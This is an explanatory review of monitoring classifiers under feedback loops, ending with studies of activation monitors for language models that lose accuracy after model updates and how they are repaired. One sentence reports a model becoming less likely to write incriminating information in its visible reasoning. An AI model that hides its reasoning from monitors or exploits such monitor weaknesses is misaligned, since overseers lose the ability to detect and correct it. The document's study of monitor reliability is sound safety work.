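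Retraining on accepted applicants can go wrong even if nobody changes their behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example, translated here into lending. Nine in ten applicants are type A, one in ten is type B, and all of them would repay. The lender's model can favour type B by any amount from zero up to some maximum. If every applicant's outcome were known, the best amount would be zero. But if the first model favours type B even slightly, the lender approves only type B. They all repay, and retraining on their results pushes the preference to its maximum.

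Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, then training the model for roughly the worst case within those limits. In simulated lending, this model performed nearly as well as one retrained with all outcomes known. However, the worst-case guarantee is weak if the limits are wide.

A lender that moves into a new market has to correct for the new mix of applicants as well. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) does this by multiplying two weights. If a type of applicant is twice as common in the new market and the lender used to approve one in five of them, each approved applicant of that type counts 2 × 5 = 10 times. The full method adds a correction that stabilizes the estimate. On intensive care records, the full method was more accurate than methods that handled only one of the two problems.

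This approach works only if every type of applicant had some chance of approval, which a strict cut-off rules out. It also assumes that approval depended only on recorded information and that similar applicants repay equally often in both markets. The lender can't confirm either assumption from its data.

### Choosing what to monitor

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) compared ways of monitoring a classifier whose predictions affect treatment. (The 2024 published version is titled *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*.) The classifier in their example predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. The doctor sees the prediction and decides whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days.

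They asked how well the classifier would predict if all patients received the same one of these two options, and considered three criteria. Negative predictive value is the counterpart of precision for patients the classifier does not flag.

| What must hold | If the hospital randomises follow-up | If doctors choose freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Average precision and negative predictive value stay above set minimums | Every patient has some chance of each option | The same, and the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome |
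| 2. The same holds in each named group of patients | As for criterion 1 | As for criterion 1 |
| 3. Predicted risks aren't too extreme for any kind of patient | No further assumption | The records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome |

Criteria 1 and 2 rely on weighting. If a certain type of patient has a 20% chance of going without an appointment, each one who does counts five times. The more doctors trust the classifier, the closer some of these chances come to zero, and the more the result depends on a few patients. When doctors choose freely, the hospital also needs time after launch to learn how they choose before it can start monitoring. Criterion 3 avoids both problems by comparing each predicted risk with the outcome under the treatment the patient received.

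In simulations of 12 kinds of deterioration, criterion 3 was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Feng and colleagues had set the alarm levels in a way that favoured the other two criteria, so criterion 3's lead is convincing. A naive monitor, which ignored the effect of treatment, was the fastest when the change affected everyone, partly because the launch itself had already lowered measured precision. In other cases it was among the slowest.

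Randomising follow-up helped only when the deterioration affected patients with appointments. When it affected patients without appointments, ordinary practice provided more of those patients and detection was faster. Feng and colleagues conclude that no design is best in every situation, but that criterion 3 with ordinary records is reasonable for this hospital.

Criterion 3 would not settle a contract dispute, though. It can raise an alarm because of one small group even when average precision is well above 0.70, and the model may have been badly calibrated for that group from the start.

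### Three remedies and their prices

Before choosing a remedy, a hospital needs to know whether its predictions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose finding out before launch by assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If the event occurs in a share *a* of one group and *b* of the other, the number of patients needed in each group is

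*N* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²].

With event rates of 30% and 20%, 144 patients per group give about an even chance of detecting the effect. With rates of 30% and 28%, the same chance requires about 4,000 per group. An 80% chance requires roughly twice as many patients in either case. The test can also miss an effect that helps some patients and harms others. It raises a serious ethical problem too, because alerts are assigned at random, regardless of how ill the patient is.

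**Withholding alerts at random.** A hospital can record all of the classifier's predictions but hide a random sample from doctors, then use the hidden ones to measure how the classifier performs under usual care. As at the clinic, checking a true precision of 0.82 against a minimum of 0.70 takes about 80 flagged patients. If alerts prevent 40% of events, hiding those 80 alerts would allow about 26 events that the hospital could have prevented. At a true precision of 0.75, the check takes 500 patients and would allow 150 such events, so checking causes more harm the closer the classifier is to its minimum.

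*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares such a hold-out group to a clinical trial and warns that people in the group lose the benefit of the score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out group. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Without a hold-out group, a retrained score would underestimate the risk of the women whom aspirin had protected, and this error would affect every later patient.

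The group should be just large enough to train an accurate score. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the total cost need only grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3) for a population of *N*. Eight times as many patients would then mean about four times the cost, so the cost per patient would be lower in a national programme than in a single clinic. Ansari and colleagues are more doubtful, because once doctors rely on the alerts, withholding them means giving some patients less than standard care.

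**Modelling the treatment.** Ansari and colleagues instead add the prevented events back in:

true precision = measured precision + (events prevented by the alerts / patients flagged).

Suppose that among 1,000 patients, the alerts raise the number treated from 50 to 130, and treatment prevents the event in 40 of the extra 80. If 100 patients were flagged and the measured precision is 0.60, the true precision is 0.60 + 40/100, or 1.00. This correction doesn't require withholding alerts from anyone, and in simulations the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones.

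But the answer depends on the estimated effect of treatment. If measured precision is 0.45 and treatment prevents the event in 35% of the extra 80 patients, true precision is 0.73. If the share is 30%, true precision is 0.69 and the classifier is below its minimum. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first, so treatment will look less effective than it is unless the records show how sick the patients were. No test on the hospital's own records can rule out this bias. The method also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts, and so far it handles only one prediction per patient.

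**Checking only untreated patients.** Treatment can't have changed untreated patients' outcomes, but these patients aren't typical of everyone flagged. Suppose 50 flagged patients have a 90% risk of the event and another 50 have a 60% risk, so precision is 0.75. If doctors treat 40 of the higher-risk patients and 10 of the lower-risk ones, 10 higher-risk and 40 lower-risk patients remain untreated. On average, 33 of these 50 will have the event, so the measured precision is 0.66, which causes a false alarm.

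*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that the check can still work if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk. In the example, untreated patients with predicted risks of 90% and 60% still have the event at those rates. The comparison is valid if doctors base their choice only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or if they also use unrecorded facts but the resulting bias stays constant. The bias would change if a doctor started to distrust the classifier and relied more on intuition. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, this kind of change reduced the chance of detecting a real change in the classifier's performance by 30%.

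The method works least well when doctors trust the classifier most. When they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, hardly any high-risk patients remained for checking the classifier, and a change concentrated among those patients took much longer to detect. A change that also affected low-risk patients took no longer to detect than before.

### Forecasts after launch

A trend fitted to data from before launch doesn't include the classifier's effect on later data. Suppose prevalence at a screening clinic has been steady at 20% for years, so the forecast is for steady precision. After launch, the same people return every year, and treatment cures everyone whose condition the classifier finds. With a sensitivity of 0.90, only 2% of patients still have the condition after the first round. If 4% of the others develop it during the year, prevalence at the second round is about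 6% and precision is about 0.53. Precision has really fallen below the minimum, because the classifier successfully found cases that were then cured.

The environment model therefore needs the classifier's decisions as an input, but the effects of those decisions are hard to estimate before anyone has observed them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, lists one method for telling whether the classifier or something outside it caused a change in the data. Acting on a forecast can also make the forecast look wrong. If the clinic predicts a violation in month 17 and prevents it by raising the decision threshold in month 16, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

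Repeated retraining sometimes settles on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a stable model by at most a fixed factor, and Valdrighi and colleagues build on this theorem. The factor is larger when the population reacts more strongly to the model. If the factor is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round, but if it is 1 or more, the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle. The theorem assumes that the lender sees every outcome and that the population always reacts to the same model in the same way, as loan applicants might if they all learned which answers raise their score.

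Criminals who learn from experience don't fit that assumption. Suppose a bank's classifier catches 90% of fraud that follows pattern A and 30% that follows pattern B. For years, 95% of fraud has followed pattern A, so sensitivity at launch is 0.87. It will fall below the bank's minimum of 0.80 once pattern B makes up more than a sixth of fraud. Extrapolating the past trend, which is flat, would not predict this. But after launch, an attempt with pattern B is seven times as likely to succeed as one with pattern A, so criminals have a strong reason to switch. If the bank retrains the classifier to catch pattern B, they have the same reason to look for another pattern it misses.

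Passive drift has no such aim. Prevalence at a clinic may change in a way that helps or harms the classifier, and it doesn't change faster because the clinic is vulnerable. An opponent looks for weak points and may do so unseen. Malware authors, for example, can test their files against security software before releasing them, so the first sign of a change may be a finished attack instead of a gradual decline. To forecast when performance will fall below the minimum, the bank would have to know what the criminals have noticed, how hard it would be for them to switch, and how they will respond to its next move. It can calculate that sensitivity would fall to 0.30 if they all switched to pattern B, but it can't predict from past data when they will.

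## Classifiers that monitor AI models after those models are updated

A company that runs a large language model knows when the model will change because it schedules the updates, whereas a bank can't know when criminals will change their methods. Such companies use classifiers to detect dangerous requests and answers. Some classifiers take the text as input, while others, known as activation monitors or probes, take the numbers that the model computes as it processes the text. The model is part of the environment in which these classifiers operate, so each update changes that environment in one step.

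### How an activation monitor works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it represents every word or piece of a word as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To build a monitor, developers run a few hundred dangerous and harmless prompts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, on them. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the system intervenes.

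These monitors need little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a full language model, using less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

The monitor's weights fit the activations of one model. Fine-tuning that model changes the activations that the same prompt produces, so the old weights may no longer separate dangerous prompts from harmless ones. This can be a concept shift for the monitor, even though the prompts and their correct labels are the same.

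Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, works out the loss in a simple case. Suppose dangerous and harmless prompts form two equally wide, round clouds of activations, and an update turns the line between their centres by an angle θ. The frozen monitor then keeps a share cos θ of the separation between the two groups, so

new AUC = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(old AUC)),

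where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from an AUC of 0.90, a turn of 30° lowers it to 0.87. The breaking point for a minimum AUC of 0.70 would be a turn of about 66°. An update can also raise every score by the same amount, which leaves the AUC unchanged but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold.

### Twelve updates and four monitors

The most systematic test so far dates from June 2026. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained monitors on two small open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and retested them without changes after 12 kinds of update:

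- Five updates were forms of quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Three of these were available only for Qwen.
- Six used LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. Duan trained the models to follow instructions, to handle unsafe requests or to remove personal information, and tested each result with the extra weights kept separate and with them merged into the model.
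- One used QLoRA, which applies the same kind of training to a quantized model.

Duan built monitors at six layers, with five training samples for each, which gave 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and sample. Before the full experiment, Duan defined a large drop as a loss of five or more points of AUC, which works like a margin, and a failure as an AUC below 0.70, which works like an absolute floor.

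| Update | Median change in AUC, points | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.2 to −0.6 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −3.7 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −3.8 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −5.7 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The results also depended on what the monitor was meant to detect. The next table covers all updates, including quantization. Its last column shows the change in sensitivity at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts.

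| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change, points | Large drops | Failures | Sensitivity, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −8.9 | 57% | 28% | −6.7 |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −2.4 | 36% | 4% | −10.0 |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −1.4 | 21% | 4% | −11.7 |
| Requests to refuse | 0.99 | −0.5 | 8% | 0% | −3.3 |

The monitor for personal information accounted for more than three quarters of all failures. After fine-tuning, 43% of its combinations were below 0.70. It started closest to the minimum, and some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handle personal information.

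The AUC understates the decline an operator would notice. The high-stakes monitor lost just over one point of AUC but nearly 12 points of sensitivity. The sensitivity figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on one or two of them.

In 42 of the combinations, Duan trained a new monitor on the updated model, and it typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The activations therefore still contained the information, but the old monitor's weights no longer matched it.

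These percentages don't estimate the share of deployed monitors that would fail, because Duan counted all six layers, whereas a developer would choose the best one, and the failures were concentrated in certain layers. The five training samples also overlapped heavily, so there were far fewer than 2,520 independent tests. But the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is too large for either problem to explain, and it appeared in both models.

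### Predicting the loss before retesting

Duan then tried to forecast how much AUC each monitor would lose, using only information available before anyone tested it on the updated model. This included the type of update, the monitor's task and layer, its original performance, and how far apart the two classes' activations were in the original model. The date of the update is known, so the forecast concerns the size of the AUC loss.

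Duan compared the predictor with lookup tables that predict the average loss in similar past cases, such as those with the same monitor at the same layer. Duan scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of losses is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than random. Each test involved something missing from the predictor's training data.

| Missing from the training data | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor |
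|---|---|---|
| The update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| The whole family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| The monitor's task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| The model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Duan had required an improvement of at least 0.05 in two of the four tests. The predictor achieved this in three, but not in the fourth, which covered unseen models. With only two models available, that test could only train the predictor on one and apply it to the other, so there is no good evidence yet that the forecast would work on a third.

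The tests on unseen updates were also easier than they appear. Merging the extra weights into the model barely changed a monitor's performance, so for six of the 12 updates, the training data still contained a nearly identical version of the update that Duan had left out. The lookup tables seem to have had no way to match these pairs, which may explain part of the predictor's lead.

Among versions of the predictor with different inputs, the best was off by an average of 2.4 points of AUC, about half the size of a large drop. That is accurate enough to decide which monitors to retest first, but not to skip retesting. By rechecking the 30% of combinations with the highest predicted risk, Duan found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops with the predictor than with the alternatives. This could help a company that hosts thousands of fine-tuned models for its customers, though a developer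 with a dozen monitors can retest them all.

### Repairing a monitor without new labels

If an update has mostly rotated the activations, it may be possible to rotate them back. Duan's cheapest repair has three steps:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a mathematical map that converts the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
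3. Apply this map to all new activations before the frozen monitor reads them.

Duan tried this on 216 combinations. It worked on all 111 that needed repair, so none required the more laborious remedies of recalibrating the scores, training on a few new labels or retraining completely. A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC to count as a success, which is a lenient standard, but typical results were much better. The monitor for personal information had lost 13 to 15 points and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Shuffling the pairs of activations or using a random rotation made performance worse, so the repair depends on correctly matching old and new activations.

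A similar method can move a monitor to a completely different model. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, used 600 unlabelled sentences to match the activations of six models from four families. On three tasks where the correct label depends only on the prompt, the transferred monitors kept 94% to 99.5% of the margin above chance (an AUC of 0.5) achieved by a monitor trained on the new model.

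The method did worse on sycophancy, where the monitor predicts whether the model will change its answer to agree with the user. The AUC of one type of monitor fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Part of the problem is that two models often behave differently on the same prompt. The old labels are then wrong for the new model, and realigning activations cannot correct them.

Repeated repairs can also fail. When Alpman and Altun transferred monitors through an intermediate model, the median result was almost as good as a direct transfer, but the worst case kept only 47% of the amount by which the direct transfer's AUC exceeded 0.5. Duan applied each update separately to the original model, so the study doesn't show how losses or repairs add up over a series of updates.

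Alpman and Altun recommend retraining if the labelled prompts are still available. A new monitor trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples, depending on the task, did as well as a transferred one. Labels are also needed to confirm that a repair has worked, even when the repair doesn't use them.

### Why other studies found smaller and larger losses

Tsatsos found almost no loss of AUC after much heavier retraining. Tsatsos applied monitors from four base models to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1. The updates rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but AUC changed by −1.1 to +2.7 points on one set of prompts and −1.5 to +5.3 on another. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Part of the rotation was probably in directions to which the monitor gives no weight.

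The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained the monitors on XSTest, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Duan also used XSTest for the most stable of the four monitors, which detects requests the model should refuse. Tsatsos also chose the layer that worked best on the training prompts.

False positives increased even though the AUC barely changed. At the default threshold, the monitors flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, but 38% to 68% of them on the reasoning models. A requirement that limited false positives could therefore have been violated without a noticeable drop in AUC.

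At the other extreme, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a tiny change in activations reduced a toxicity classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. They added artificial noise instead of updating a model, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The noise also seems to have been much larger than they state. By their formula, a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions turns a vector of length 1 by about 31°, not the 1° they give. Random noise is harder to withstand than a rotation that affects all prompts alike, and realignment can't undo it.

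The experiment is more useful as a warning about monitoring without labels. Accuracy fell to 52%, while the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. An operator who used average confidence to estimate accuracy would have overestimated it by 21 points.

### The performance levels that developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a deployed safety system in which activation classifiers and a text classifier pass suspicious conversations to a language model, which decides whether to block the answer. On test conversations chosen to be difficult, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI presents these figures as measurements, and the section of the card that reports them doesn't set a minimum or give a false positive rate.

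The system is hard to judge without its false positive rate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the system catches 80.6% of those. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless requests, it produces about 12 false positives for every true positive. If it flags 0.01%, it produces roughly one.

OpenAI trains and tunes the activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published eight weeks later, describes the same design and a new evaluation of the whole system, so OpenAI rechecks performance at a major release. OpenAI does not state in these sections whether smaller updates between releases trigger the same check.

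Text monitors can also lose information when the model they monitor is updated. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a monitor that reads this reasoning has less evidence to use.

Other developers compare safeguards across models or weigh one kind of error against another. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable of cyberattacks. An update can therefore change both how sensitive a monitor is and how sensitive it needs to be. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of false positives and missed attacks, which finds the best compromise but doesn't guarantee that the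 classifier meets a minimum level of performance.

### A test at every update

A trend fitted to past performance, which a clinic might use for gradual drift, is of little use here because some types of update can lower performance much more than others. Suppose the monitor for personal information starts with an AUC of 0.855 and the first three updates are quantizations that each lower it by 0.002. A straight line would predict that the AUC stays above the minimum of 0.70 for more than 70 further updates. A single round of fine-tuning could then lower it by 0.15, from 0.849 to 0.699. A more suitable environment model would be a release calendar with an expected drop in performance for each type of update.

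The developer can also do something that the clinic can't, which is to test the monitor under the new conditions before they begin. If the correct label depends only on the prompt, the developer can reuse the same labelled prompts for every update, with no label delay. A requirement might read:

> Before an updated model goes into service, the monitor shall flag at least 90% of dangerous test prompts and at most 0.1% of harmless ones, each with 95% confidence. Otherwise, the previous model shall stay in service until the developer repairs the monitor and repeats the test.

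If the monitor's true sensitivity is 95%, about 185 dangerous prompts are enough for an 80% chance of passing the first part. The second part needs about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives. The developer should keep all these prompts out of the monitor's training data, including any data used to repair the monitor. If the monitor predicts the model's own behaviour, someone also has to run the new model and label what it does.

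Such a test covers only the change in the model. Users' requests also change between updates, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not generalise well to long ones. A monitor could pass the test on the day of the update and still fall below its minimum months later as users paste in longer documents, so the developer also needs regular labelled samples of current traffic.
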